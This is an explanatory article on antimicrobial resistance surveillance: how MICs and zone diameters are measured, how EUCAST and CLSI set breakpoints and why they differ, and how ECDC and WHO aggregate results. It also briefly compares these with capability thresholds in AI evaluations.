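# Antimicrobial resistance surveillance and cross-laboratory measurement standardization

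## How a bacterium comes to be called resistant, and who collects the results

Antimicrobial resistance is the ability of a microbe to keep growing despite a drug that would normally kill it or stop its growth. Bacteria gain it through mutation or by taking up genes from other bacteria, which leaves doctors with fewer antibiotics that work. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the EU's public health agency, estimates from 2020 data that resistant infections directly cause more than 35,000 deaths a year in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The estimate appears in ECDC's annual report, *Antimicrobial resistance in the EU/EEA (EARS-Net)* (2025).

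Health authorities learn whether and where resistance is rising by collecting the results that hospital laboratories produce during patient care. Several steps separate a patient's sample from a national resistance figure, and two careful laboratories can differ at any of them.

### From a blood sample to a number

When a patient arrives at a hospital with a high fever, a nurse may draw blood into bottles of nutrient broth, which the laboratory keeps warm until any bacteria have multiplied enough to detect. A technician then spreads a drop of the broth on a plate of solid growth medium and, usually by the next day, picks colonies of a single kind of bacterium. A strain grown this way from one patient's sample is called an isolate.

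The laboratory then identifies the species, often by mass spectrometry, which compares the isolate's proteins with a library of known bacteria. The threshold for resistance depends on the species. The European Committee on Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing (EUCAST) publishes Europe's thresholds, and its *Breakpoint tables for interpretation of MICs and zone diameters* (2026) has separate sheets for about thirty species and groups. Since January 2026, its staphylococcal thresholds for the antibiotic daptomycin have applied only to *Staphylococcus aureus*. A laboratory that mistakes a related staphylococcus for *S. aureus* will apply a daptomycin threshold that is not valid for that species.

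Next comes the susceptibility test. In the reference method, broth microdilution, the technician fills a row of small wells with broth and adds antibiotic so that each well holds twice the concentration of the one before. Every well then receives the same quantity of bacteria, and the row incubates overnight. By international convention the series runs up and down from 1 mg/L. Part of the row might look like this for two isolates:

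| Antibiotic in the well (mg/L) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate A | growth | growth | clear | clear |
| Isolate B | growth | growth | growth | clear |

The minimum inhibitory concentration, or MIC, is the lowest concentration without visible growth, which is 1 mg/L for isolate A and 2 mg/L for isolate B. The series has no steps in between, so the lowest concentration that would actually stop an isolate with an MIC of *m* lies above *m*/2 and no higher than *m*. Isolate A might need 0.95 mg/L and isolate B 1.05 mg/L, a difference of about a tenth, and their MICs would still differ by a factor of two. Another isolate that needed only 0.55 mg/L would have the same MIC as isolate A.

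The doubling series also produces awkward decimals that standards bodies shorten, which has confused people. EUCAST's list of frequently asked questions (2026) includes how to interpret an MIC of 0.125 against a threshold printed as 0.12. Both figures refer to the same step of the series.

Disk diffusion tests bacteria on an agar plate instead of in a row of wells. The technician suspends the bacteria in saline to a fixed cloudiness, spreads the suspension over a plate of Mueller-Hinton agar (a standard growth jelly) and lays paper disks on it, each loaded with a set amount of one antibiotic. The drug spreads outward, weakening with distance, and the bacteria grow only where it is too weak to stop them. After incubating the plate overnight, the technician measures the zone diameter, which is the diameter in millimetres of the clear ring around each disk. A wider ring means a more susceptible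 isolate, unlike a higher MIC, which means a more resistant one.

The width of the inhibition zone depends on the plate as well as the bacterium. EUCAST specifies an agar depth of 4.0 ± 0.5 mm. It tells laboratories whose plates are consistently 3.5 to 3.7 mm deep to correct them, even though these are within the tolerance, because consistently shallow plates are more likely to give wrong zones. Calcium and magnesium in the agar affect the zones for aminoglycosides, a family of antibiotics that includes gentamicin, and traces of thymidine affect those for trimethoprim. Laboratories catch such faults by testing control strains whose zones they already know. If gentamicin gives a zone outside the control range with the control strain of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, the agar may contain too much or too little calcium or magnesium.

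Many laboratories leave most of this work to a machine that incubates a small panel of wells, tracks growth optically and prints both an MIC and an interpretation. In *Widespread implementation of EUCAST breakpoints for antibacterial susceptibility testing in Europe*, Brown, Cantón and colleagues (2015) noted that an automated system was already the main method in many laboratories. EUCAST treats commercial systems as surrogates for the reference method. The manufacturer must guarantee their accuracy, and the user must check the results with control strains. The interpretation depends on the thresholds in the machine's software, which can be out of date. According to Brown and colleagues, some laboratories would have switched to the European thresholds but for delays in loading them into automated systems.

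### From a number to a letter

An MIC of 2 mg/L is of little use to a doctor at a bedside, who needs to know whether the drug is likely to work. The laboratory therefore compares the MIC or the zone diameter with a breakpoint, the value at which a standard changes an isolate's category. A committee picks each breakpoint by weighing laboratory, dosing and clinical evidence. In EUCAST's system the categories are these:

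- S (susceptible, standard dosing): treatment at the usual dose will probably succeed.
- I (susceptible, increased exposure): treatment will probably succeed because more of the drug reaches the bacteria, either through a changed dosing regimen or because the drug concentrates at the site of infection.
- R (resistant): treatment will probably fail even with increased exposure.

The letter I has a different meaning in the American standard, which is one source of trouble when people compare the two.

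EUCAST's worked example has the breakpoints S ≤ 1 mg/L and R > 8 mg/L. Isolate A, with an MIC of 1 mg/L, is S. Isolate B, with an MIC of 2 mg/L, falls between the breakpoints and is I. The example's disk-test breakpoints are S ≥ 22 mm and R < 18 mm, so an inhibition zone of 18 to 21 mm is I. If the committee lowered the resistant breakpoint to R > 1 mg/L, isolate B would become R, even though its MIC, its genes and the patient had not changed.

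Revised breakpoints have substantially changed reported resistance rates. When EUCAST gave anaerobic bacteria (those that live without oxygen) breakpoints for individual species, several of the new values were much lower than the old ones. The change raised the meropenem resistance rate in *Bacteroides fragilis*, a gut bacterium, from 5 to 17 percent, according to a user's question that EUCAST published. Smaller revisions are routine. EUCAST issued one version of its tables on 1 January 2026 and another on 24 June, and the January version changed the breakpoints for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole in most of the major groups of bacteria. A laboratory that tested one isolate in December and again in January could obtain the same MIC but report a different category.

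The tables also contain cases in which the letter barely depends on a measurement. For some pairs of bacterium and drug, EUCAST deliberately sets the susceptible breakpoint at an unreachable 0.001 mg/L. Even bacteria without detectable resistance are then reported as I, so that doctors know they must always use the higher dose. For other pairs the table has a dash, meaning that the drug is unsuitable, and a laboratory that lists the drug at all should report R without running a test. Where the table has "IE", for insufficient evidence, a technician can measure an MIC but has no breakpoint to compare it with. EUCAST also marks some intervals close to a breakpoint as an "area of technical uncertainty", where it considers any category doubtful.

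Because the categories concern treatment, they assume a particular dose. EUCAST's breakpoints for cefuroxime in *Escherichia coli*, for example, apply only to 1.5 g three times a day. EUCAST also publishes epidemiological cut-offs, or ECOFFs, for people more interested in the bacteria than in treating a patient. A species' ECOFF is the highest MIC among members with no detectable acquired resistance, and it does not depend on dose. An isolate with an MIC above the ECOFF shows signs of acquired resistance but may still be treatable.

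### From the laboratory report to the database

The doctor receives a list of antibiotics with a letter beside each. The same results go to a national surveillance network, which in Europe sends them to ECDC once a year. ECDC keeps only the first isolate of each species from each patient in a year, so a person whose blood the hospital tests ten times counts once. It also combines related drugs by taking the worst result, so an isolate that is I to imipenem and R to meropenem, both carbapenems, counts as R to the carbapenems as a group.

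ECDC bases its analysis on the letters because the MICs and zone diameters are missing for a large part of the data. It counts an isolate as resistant if the local laboratory interpreted it as R. This is practical, since laboratories can always supply a letter, but when a breakpoint changes, analysts cannot reclassify old isolates from the letter alone, as they could with the MIC. A trend line that crosses a revision may therefore combine a change in the bacteria with the effect of the new breakpoint.

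### The bodies that set the standards and gather the results

The World Health Organization (WHO) commissioned an international collaborative study to standardise susceptibility testing, but the effort failed, according to slides on EUCAST's history (EUCAST, 2024). During the 1970s, Britain, France, Germany, Sweden, the United States and other countries had separate committees. The European Society of Clinical Microbiology and Infectious Diseases founded EUCAST in 1997 to bring the European ones together. The society now runs EUCAST jointly with ECDC and the national committees of France, Germany, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom, according to EUCAST's *The European Committee on Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing*. EUCAST sets breakpoints, develops test methods and maintains a public database of MIC and zone distributions. Its free documents helped it spread, as did the European Medicines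 Agency's decision in 2005 to use its breakpoints when licensing new antibiotics.

The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) is the older American counterpart. US health agencies, the College of American Pathologists and others started it in 1967 as the National Committee for Clinical Laboratory Standards, and it took its present name in 2005. According to CLSI's *History & Impact*, its 292 standards and guidelines are used in more than 155 countries. These cover every kind of laboratory work, so that figure is not a count of the countries that use CLSI's breakpoints. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration recognised, in whole or in part, many of the CLSI standards that contain reference methods and breakpoints for bacteria and fungi. The Indian Council of Medical Research recommends CLSI guidelines for surveillance so that its data stay comparable, according to *Interpretation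 of Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing Using European Committee on Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing*. WHO accepts both standards for surveillance.

European laboratories also used to rely on CLSI. Brown and colleagues examined which breakpoints laboratories reported using when they took part in an external quality assessment, in which an organiser sends identical, already characterised samples to many laboratories and compares their results. In September 2009, 67.5 percent of 775 laboratories used CLSI breakpoints and 22.2 percent used EUCAST's or a system derived from them. By May 2012, among 807 laboratories, the CLSI share had fallen to 38.4 percent and the EUCAST share had risen to 61.2 percent. Brown and Cantón were EUCAST's scientific secretary and chairman, but the laboratories reported the figures themselves, and a separate British scheme showed the same shift. The set of participants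 varied slightly from year to year, too little to explain a shift of that size.

The European Antimicrobial Resistance Surveillance Network (EARS-Net) collects results but does not set breakpoints. It started in 1998 as a project funded by the European Commission and the Dutch health ministry, and ECDC took it over on 1 January 2010, according to ECDC's *European Antimicrobial Resistance Surveillance Network (EARS-Net)*. All thirty countries of the European Economic Area now report to it. The network follows eight bacterial species and accepts only isolates from blood and cerebrospinal fluid, because doctors in one country may send a urine sample for every suspected infection and doctors in another only for stubborn ones, whereas bacteria in the blood are serious everywhere. Starting with the data for 2019, EARS-Net has accepted only results based on EUCAST breakpoints.

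WHO runs the Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System (GLASS), which it launched on 22 October 2015. GLASS gives countries a common approach to collecting, analysing and sharing national data, and helps those without surveillance systems to build them. *The World Health Organization Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System* (2023) records that 42 countries had enrolled by the first call for data in July 2017. By the end of 2024, 127 countries and three territories had joined, AJMC (2025) reported. Not all members report data, and WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) has data from 104 countries for 2023. GLASS covers more types of infection than EARS-Net, including urinary and gastrointestinal infections and gonorrhoea as well as bloodstream infections. ECDC forwards the European data to GLASS, so a single isolate from a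 hospital in Lisbon can appear in Portuguese, European and global statistics.

### Percentage and incidence

Surveillance systems summarise their isolates in two main ways. The resistance percentage is the number of resistant isolates divided by all isolates tested for that bacterium and antibiotic. Incidence is the number of resistant infections per 100,000 people per year. Since most countries' laboratories cover only part of the population, ECDC divides the resistant cases by the population that the reporting laboratories serve. Two invented countries show how far the measures can diverge:

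| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 10 million |
| Share of the population that the laboratories cover | 50% | 50% |
| *E. coli* isolates from blood in a year | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Resistant isolates | 300 | 250 |
| Resistance percentage | 300 / 2,000 = 15% | 250 / 1,000 = 25% |
| Incidence per 100,000 | 300 / 5 million = 6 | 250 / 5 million = 5 |

Country B has the higher percentage and Country A the higher incidence. Both comparisons are correct. A doctor in Country B needs the percentage when choosing a first antibiotic for a patient with *E. coli* in the blood, because one in four such infections will not respond to the drug in this example. The incidence measures the burden on the population, and the EU uses it for its 2030 resistance targets.

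Each measure is also prone to its own errors. ECDC warns that if doctors take blood cultures only after a first treatment has failed, the susceptible infections never reach the laboratory. Suppose doctors in Country B do this, and more thorough testing would have found another 750 isolates, all susceptible. The percentage would drop from 25 to about 14, just below Country A's, and the incidence would stay at 5. Incidence depends on coverage, which national officials have to estimate. If the laboratories in Country A actually serve 40 percent of the population, its incidence is 7.5 and its percentage is still 15. Where doctors seldom take blood cultures, resistant infections also go uncounted, so a low incidence can result from too little testing.

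### The same question about AI systems

People who test AI systems follow similar steps. A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do and produces a score. The evaluator runs the model in a harness, the software that surrounds it during the test (tools, memory, prompts, limits and scoring code). The harness can affect the score much as the depth of the agar affects the width of a ring. Companies and governments also set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which they say extra safeguards are due. These relate to scores roughly as breakpoints relate to MICs. Evidence from both fields is needed to judge how well the comparison holds. In both, when two bodies report different figures, the question is whether the difference comes from the thing they measured, the method, the threshold or the sample.

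## How EUCAST and CLSI set their thresholds, and why they differ

EUCAST and CLSI use the same three kinds of evidence: the spread of MICs within a species, the amount of drug that reaches the bacteria at a given dose, and the outcomes of patients who received the drug. Weinstein and Lewis, then chair and vice-chair of the CLSI subcommittee, write in *The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute Subcommittee on Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing* (2020) that none of these is enough on its own to set a breakpoint. The two bodies often publish different breakpoint tables from the same data, partly because they handle uncertainty differently and partly because they use the letter I for different purposes.

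### The spread of MICs and the ECOFF

When a laboratory measures a drug's MIC for several hundred *E. coli* isolates with no acquired resistance to it, the values cluster around a peak and thin out within a few doubling steps on either side. They vary partly because strains differ and partly because a repeat test of the same isolate can come out a step higher or lower. Microbiologists call this group the wild type. Isolates with acquired resistance have higher MICs, which sometimes form a separate cluster and sometimes a tail that overlaps the wild type. The ECOFF marks the upper end of the wild-type group.

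EUCAST needed such a marker when it began to merge Europe's breakpoints, because it had to establish what normal bacteria look like before it could define abnormal ones. Kahlmeter and Turnidge, who have both held senior posts at EUCAST, report in *The determination of epidemiological cut-off values requires a systematic and joint approach* that bacteria of a well-defined species without acquired resistance behave identically wherever they come from, if laboratories use equivalent methods. If they are right, a committee can pool results from different countries and decades. EUCAST's *MIC distributions and ECOFFs* describes data from people and animals collected over 70 years, and its *MIC and zone distributions and ECOFFs* puts the total at more than 40,000 distributions. A laboratory can also check its own work against the pooled data, since the peak of its wild-type isolates should fall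 within one doubling step of EUCAST's.

EUCAST's written procedure, *Harmonisation of breakpoints for existing antimicrobial agents* (2025), requires complete distributions, which excludes much of the published literature because it gives only summary values or categories. Before combining datasets, the secretariat also checks for truncated ranges and for wild types that disagree with other data. In *Validation of Antibiotic Susceptibility Testing Guidelines in a Routine Clinical Microbiology Laboratory*, Hombach, Courvalin and Böttger (2014) compared EUCAST's guidelines with a large set of zone diameters from clinical isolates. They warned about combining data from different sources and argued that the amount of antibiotic in the disk affects how well a test separates wild-type bacteria from the rest.

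Treatment can fail even when an isolate's MIC is below the ECOFF, because some wild-type bacteria are naturally less susceptible to a drug. A high MIC also doesn't identify the cause of resistance. EUCAST's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the ECOFF as the most sensitive growth-based sign of acquired resistance but adds that several mechanisms can raise an isolate's MIC above it. Some *Staphylococcus aureus* isolates are resistant despite having MICs below the penicillin breakpoint, because they produce penicillinase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin. EUCAST tells laboratories that detect the enzyme to report these isolates as resistant whatever the MIC.

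The committees use MIC distributions mainly to avoid placing a breakpoint in the middle of the wild type, where ordinary test variation would move a species' normal isolates between categories. For nitrofurantoin, a drug for bladder infections, the ECOFF is 32 mg/L for *Enterococcus faecalis* and 256 mg/L for *E. faecium*. The breakpoint of S ≤ 64 mg/L suits *E. faecalis* but would split the *E. faecium* distribution, so EUCAST excluded *E. faecium*, for which it also lacked evidence that the drug works.

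When other evidence is limited, the ECOFF can become the main support for a clinical breakpoint. EUCAST relied on the ECOFF and two older papers for clindamycin in staphylococci. In its 2025 review of trimethoprim, EUCAST concluded that neither clinical nor exposure data supported the old breakpoints well, and it based the new ones on the ECOFFs for *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*. An R result then mainly means that the isolate has acquired resistance, and it is a weaker guide to the chance of a cure than the definition of the category suggests.

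CLSI calls the same concept the epidemiological cutoff value, or ECV. In definitions that appear in Mayo Clinic Laboratories' *Susceptibility Interpretative Category Definitions*, CLSI instructs laboratories to report results based on an ECV as wild type or non-wild type, never as S, I or R.

### How much drug reaches the bacteria

After a dose, the drug's concentration in the blood rises and then falls as the body clears it. Part of the drug binds to blood proteins, and only the unbound (free) part acts on bacteria. Pharmacologists summarise a day's exposure as the area under the curve of free concentration against time, in mg·h/L. A patient whose free concentration averages 1.5 mg/L over 24 hours has an exposure of 24 × 1.5 = 36 mg·h/L.

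The effect of some antibiotics, including levofloxacin and its relatives, depends on the ratio of this exposure to the MIC. The effect of penicillins and related drugs depends more on how much of the day the free concentration stays above the MIC. Experiments in the laboratory, in infected animals and sometimes in patients show how high the ratio or the share of time must be, and committees call this value the target.

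An illustrative drug shows how a target becomes a threshold. Its free 24-hour exposure is 36 mg·h/L and its target ratio is 72, so the highest MIC that the standard dose can handle is:

MIC = exposure ÷ target ratio = 36 ÷ 72 = 0.5 mg/L

If doctors double the dose and exposure rises in proportion, it reaches 72 mg·h/L and the limit becomes 72 ÷ 72 = 1 mg/L. EUCAST normally bases the susceptible breakpoint on the standard dose and the resistant breakpoint on the higher one. This drug would have breakpoints of S ≤ 0.5 mg/L and R > 1 mg/L, and an isolate with an MIC of 1 mg/L would be I.

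The calculation so far concerns one typical patient, but patients clear drugs at different rates. Committees therefore use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer generates thousands of virtual patients from the measured ranges of body size, clearance rate and protein binding, gives each the same dose, and calculates the share who reach the target at each MIC. This share is called the probability of target attainment.

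The figures below continue the illustration and assume that the standard dose gives the median patient an exposure of 36 mg·h/L. In the first two columns, about two-thirds of patients have exposures within a factor of 1.35 of the median. The last column covers a more varied group, such as patients in intensive care, where about two-thirds have exposures within a factor of 1.8.

| MIC (mg/L) | Standard dose | Double dose | Standard dose, more varied patients |
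|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | over 99% | over 99% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 99% | over 99% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 12% |

At 0.5 mg/L, the limit based on the median patient, half the patients miss the target. A committee that wanted at least 90 percent to reach it would lower the limit for the standard dose to 0.25 mg/L. For the more varied patients, it would have to lower the limit again, to 0.125 mg/L, even though the bacteria, drug and dose are the same.

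EUCAST lists several options for calculating a threshold from drug exposure. The target can be to stop growth or to kill 90 to 99.9 percent of the bacteria, the simulations can model healthy volunteers or patients, and the required attainment rate can be 90, 95 or 99 percent. Depending on these choices, thresholds can differ by several doubling steps. Most calculations also use drug levels in blood plasma or the fluid lining the lungs as a stand-in for the level at the site of infection. For older antibiotics, the committees may have no exposure data. EUCAST therefore warns laboratories never to use a cut-off based on exposure data alone in place of a missing clinical breakpoint.

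Cefuroxime, an older antibiotic related to penicillin, shows how exposure data and MIC distributions can favor different breakpoints. The exposure data supported a breakpoint of 4 mg/L for a dose of 0.75 g three times a day and 8 mg/L for twice that dose. But 4 mg/L falls in the middle of the wild-type MIC distribution of *E. coli*. EUCAST raised the susceptible breakpoint to 8 mg/L so that repeat tests would agree, and specified the higher dose to compensate. A hospital that adopts this breakpoint but keeps the lower dose will undertreat some of the patients whose isolates it reports as susceptible.

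### Whether patients recover

Clinical outcomes are the most direct evidence of whether a drug will work, but committees seldom have enough of them. EUCAST asks for clinical results grouped by the MIC of the infecting isolate. It acknowledges that for established drugs nobody may have collected these formally, or that doctors may have given the drug mostly in combination with others. Trials of new drugs usually enrol patients whose bacteria look susceptible, so they include few patients at the high MICs where the committee has to set its threshold.

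Patients can also recover for reasons other than the drug. Users told EUCAST that their doctors were satisfied with cefuroxime tablets for infections with *Haemophilus influenzae*, a common cause of ear and sinus infections. EUCAST answered that many such infections clear up without treatment, so good results are weak evidence that the drug works. Conversely, a patient can die of cancer or organ failure even though the antibiotic is working. A comparison of patients whose bacteria had high and low MICs may therefore reflect differences in how ill the patients were, and only random assignment to treatments removes most of that problem.

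When the published evidence is too weak, the committees sometimes withhold or withdraw a breakpoint. The American Society for Microbiology's *January 2026 AAR Insights and Discussion* (2026) contains written answers from EUCAST and CLSI experts. In it, a participant objected that doxycycline works well against *Acinetobacter*, a hospital bacterium. Gunnar Kahlmeter of EUCAST replied that the drug looks promising in the laboratory but that the clinical data are unconvincing. Patricia Simner, speaking for CLSI, said that it had reviewed the evidence and removed its doxycycline breakpoints for *Acinetobacter*.

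The MERINO trial, which Patrick Harris, Paul Tambyah and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2018, gave the committees unusually direct evidence on piperacillin-tazobactam. Many *E. coli* and *Klebsiella* isolates make enzymes that destroy ceftriaxone, a standard hospital antibiotic. Doctors usually treat infections caused by these bacteria with a carbapenem such as meropenem, but heavy use of carbapenems favours bacteria that resist them. Piperacillin-tazobactam looked like a possible substitute, because tazobactam blocks many of the enzymes and laboratories often report these isolates as susceptible to the combination.

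Harris and colleagues recruited adults with such bloodstream infections in 26 hospitals in nine countries. Each patient's isolate was resistant to ceftriaxone and susceptible to piperacillin-tazobactam in the hospital's own tests. The researchers randomly assigned patients to 4.5 g of piperacillin-tazobactam every six hours or 1 g of meropenem every eight hours. They tested whether 30-day mortality on piperacillin-tazobactam would exceed that on meropenem by no more than 5 percentage points. They stopped the trial early. Twenty-three of 187 patients (12.3 percent) had died on piperacillin-tazobactam, compared with 7 of 191 (3.7 percent) on meropenem.

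Some of the excess mortality may have come from inaccurate susceptibility tests at the hospitals. Andrew Henderson and colleagues (2021) retested 320 of the trial's isolates by broth microdilution in one central laboratory and found that about 6 percent were non-susceptible to piperacillin-tazobactam, with MICs above 16 mg/L. Among the patients whose isolates were retested, excess mortality on piperacillin-tazobactam was 8 percentage points. Excluding those with non-susceptible isolates reduced it to 5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1 to 10. The smaller estimate still suggests harm, but it comes from a post hoc analysis with few deaths. MERINO is therefore strong evidence against relying on a routine "susceptible" report for this drug in this kind of infection, but weaker evidence about patients whose isolates truly have low MICs.

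Both committees have since tightened their piperacillin-tazobactam breakpoints for *E. coli* and its relatives. EUCAST removed its I category in 2021, which made isolates with an MIC of 16 mg/L resistant. In its published explanation, it cited uncertain clinical outcomes at that MIC, the lack of an established practice of giving 4 g every six hours by slow infusion, and the difficulty of measuring MICs reliably around 16 mg/L. It did not mention MERINO by name. CLSI lowered its susceptible breakpoint from 16 to 8 mg/L in 2022 and placed an MIC of 16 mg/L in a dose-dependent category that calls for infusions lasting several hours. The committees agree that the ordinary regimen is inadequate at 16 mg/L but disagree on whether hospitals can be relied on to give the slower infusions.

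### Who decides, and who pays

Weinstein and Lewis compared the two committees in 2020, from the perspective of having run one of them. The table combines their account with EUCAST's 2025 procedure and the experts' answers from January 2026.

| | CLSI | EUCAST |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Individual experts from any country, excluding employees of companies that depend on drug sales | Officers, delegates of national breakpoint committees and two representatives of other countries |
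| Decision meetings | Two a year, open to the public | Five a year, closed |
| Companies | Sit among the advisers and take part in open meetings | Present data on request and comment in consultations |
| Interest statements | On the public website | With the chair, available on request |
| Minutes | Online | Online |
| Formal appeal | Yes | No |
| Breakpoint tables | Free to read online after registration | Free to download |

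Weinstein and Lewis defend industry's presence at CLSI meetings, arguing that drug and device companies have knowledge the committee needs and that open meetings restrain anyone tempted to push a commercial interest. Between 150 and 200 people typically attend. CLSI's *2026 June AST Meeting Agenda Summary Minutes* (2026) list advisers from the device makers BD and Beckman Coulter, the FDA, and the Pan American Health Organization. EUCAST's chairman, Sören Gatermann, also attended as an adviser. In 2020, Weinstein and Lewis complained that EUCAST had never given CLSI an equivalent seat.

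EUCAST makes its decisions in closed meetings, but its procedure provides for two rounds of written consultation first, one on preliminary breakpoints and one on tentative ones. Kahlmeter pointed to this process when a participant asked what influence countries such as Nigeria have. Any interested country can form a national committee and send a member to EUCAST's General Committee, which reviews proposals, and anyone can respond to a consultation. Outsiders can't watch EUCAST reach a decision, as they can with CLSI, but they can comment on the draft in writing and read the minutes later.

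Public and professional bodies pay for much of EUCAST's work. Kahlmeter and Brown's *Harmonization of Antimicrobial Breakpoints in Europe* lists EUCAST's early funders as the European infectious-disease society, the European Union and the national breakpoint committees. EUCAST now produces documents partly under contract to ECDC, and anyone may reuse them if they credit EUCAST and do not sell the material. CLSI is a non-profit organisation with almost 2,000 volunteers and a salaried staff. Anyone who registers can now read its main breakpoint tables online for free, but it charges for much of its other guidance, with lower prices for poorer countries.

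Weinstein and Lewis say that the assumed dose has rarely been the reason EUCAST and CLSI breakpoints differ, because companies often use the same trials to win approval in America and Europe. They make an exception for older drugs and for parts of the world with other prescribing habits. When EUCAST reviews an old drug, it asks the national committees for their recommended doses, adopts those common to most countries, and has to take wide differences between countries into account when setting the final breakpoint. It publishes the doses alongside its tables.

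EUCAST and CLSI also each specify their own laboratory methods, and some of their disks contain different amounts of the same drug. CLSI assessed EUCAST's disks in 2016 and found no significant change in how isolates were categorized. It kept its own disks because the studies needed to switch would have been expensive and of little benefit to patients. Simner said a laboratory may still use the other body's breakpoint where its own has none, as long as it also uses that body's test method.

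### The FDA's separate role

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the legal authority to set breakpoints, which it does through its drug-evaluation centre. Until the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, it printed them in each drug's label. It now keeps them on a website, where it can recognise the breakpoints of an approved standards organisation. CLSI has obtained approval as one.

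The FDA does not automatically recognise CLSI's breakpoints. When CLSI revises one, it sends the FDA its reasons, and the agency usually replies within six months, according to Titus in the pathologists' magazine *CAP Today*. Simner told Titus that the FDA tends to agree, though not always. By 2020 the FDA had listed most of CLSI's breakpoints. In January 2025 it recognised CLSI's current tables as a whole, and as of 2026 its website still shows only the exceptions and additions. CLSI issues new tables every year, however, so a revision from January can go half the year without FDA recognition.

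Manufacturers of automated test systems need the FDA's clearance to sell in the United States, and the agency judges their machines against the breakpoints it recognises. A hospital may therefore own a machine whose breakpoints lag behind CLSI's current table. Europe has no exact equivalent to this arrangement. According to Kahlmeter, CLSI has to respect the FDA's processes, while EUCAST cooperates with the European Medicines Agency without a legal duty to follow it.

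### What the letter I means

For decades "intermediate" carried several messages at once. Meledandri, in training slides for a Rome health authority, lists four that EUCAST itself identified in the old definition:

- The effect of treatment is uncertain.
- The drug may work where the body concentrates it, as the kidneys do in urine.
- The drug may work at a high dose.
- The result lies in a buffer zone that absorbs small technical errors.

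A doctor who saw an I could not tell which of these applied, and many simply avoided the drug.

In 2019 EUCAST kept the letter I but gave it its present meaning, "susceptible, increased exposure". It moved the buffer zone out of the categories and into its areas of technical uncertainty. EUCAST's *Area of Technical Uncertainty (ATU) in antimicrobial susceptibility testing* (2020) describes these as warnings to laboratory staff that do not change the S, I or R category. Staff may repeat the test, consult the doctor or ignore the warning, depending on how serious the infection is and what other drugs are available.

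CLSI kept its "intermediate" category partly to allow for technical variability, as Weinstein and Lewis explain. Suppose a drug has breakpoints of S ≤ 8 and R > 8 mg/L, and a laboratory tests an isolate whose usual MIC is 8 mg/L. An ordinary error of one doubling dilution upward changes the result from susceptible to resistant, and a doctor may then reject a drug that could have saved the patient. If 16 mg/L is classed as intermediate, the same error gives an I result instead. EUCAST's system still permits the susceptible-to-resistant error wherever it has no I category, and relies on laboratories to heed the warning.

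CLSI has another category for higher doses, "susceptible-dose dependent" (SDD), which it applies to some drugs with several common regimens. Weinstein and Lewis write that, in practice, a CLSI "SDD" and a EUCAST "I" mean much the same thing to the doctor. EUCAST objects to the name SDD because every breakpoint depends on the dose. CLSI also marks some intermediate breakpoints with a caret to show that the drug concentrates in urine.

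An I result encourages the use of levofloxacin against pneumococci under EUCAST, but discourages the use of colistin, a last-resort drug, under CLSI. EUCAST abolished the S category for levofloxacin against pneumococci. As *Ten Issues for Updating in Community-Acquired Pneumonia* explains, the whole wild type became I, to push doctors towards 0.5 g twice a day instead of once. The bacteria had not become harder to treat. For colistin, CLSI has an I and an R but no S, because it doubts that the drug works well and wants doctors to try alternatives first. EUCAST has no I for colistin, because doctors cannot really raise the dose.

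Kahlmeter's rule of thumb for *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that most drugs act on only weakly, is that a EUCAST I corresponds to a CLSI S with a reminder about exposure. Counting both I and R as "non-susceptible" therefore gives a higher figure from European reports than from American ones, even where the two standards would lead to the same treatment.

Doctors and laboratories needed time to adapt to the new I. In January 2026, a participant from Pakistan asked how to explain it to clinicians who still took it for a buffer zone. Kahlmeter answered that several European countries had called the problem unsolvable and that everyone had accepted the change within a year or two. Adaptation seems to have been slower in Switzerland. Mancini (2025) reported in *SAC information and recommendations after the 23rd session* that the Swiss Antibiogram Committee still saw laboratories reporting I in different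 ways six years after the change, and would recommend following EUCAST wherever possible.

### One breakpoint for the world

If a hospital in Boston reports a bacterium as susceptible and one in Berlin reports the same bacterium, with the same MIC, as resistant, at least one of them is giving its doctors poorer advice than it could, unless the two use different doses. Stephen Brecher argued for merging the two systems in 2019, and both sides replied. *Reply from Kirn and Sharp to Brecher* (2019), from the CLSI side, accepts that a single set of breakpoints would reduce confusion and simplify global surveillance, but describes significant barriers. *Reply from Kahlmeter and Giske to Brecher* (2019), from the EUCAST side, predicts that most colleagues would applaud a merger if the new committee were non-commercial, neutral towards industry and transparent in its decisions, and made its tables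 free. CLSI would have to change how it funds its work to meet those terms.

Device makers would also gain from a merger. They now have to load and validate two sets of thresholds, and Weinstein and Lewis expect a single set to make it cheaper and simpler to add new drugs and breakpoints to the devices.

Differences in dose are the main scientific argument for keeping separate breakpoints. In the illustration above, the breakpoint should be 0.5 mg/L in a country that gives the standard dose but can be 1 mg/L in one that gives twice as much. If both used 1 mg/L, the first would undertreat patients, and if both used 0.5 mg/L, the second would give up a drug that works there. This reasoning is sound in principle, but if Weinstein and Lewis are right, dose has rarely caused the present differences between EUCAST and CLSI. The argument also supports a common table with a separate line for each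 dose at least as much as it supports two committees.

Europe's history suggests that committees can agree on breakpoints even when doses differ. At least seven sets of MIC breakpoints were once in use there. A Swedish laboratory classed *E. coli* as susceptible to cefotaxime at MICs up to 0.5 mg/L, while one that followed the American standard of the time used a limit of 8 mg/L, sixteen times as high. Six national committees with their own prescribing traditions began to work through the drugs together in 2002, and by 2010 they had agreed on breakpoints for all commonly used agents. They shared a regulator for new medicines and had the support of a European society, whereas CLSI and EUCAST have no regulator or society in common.

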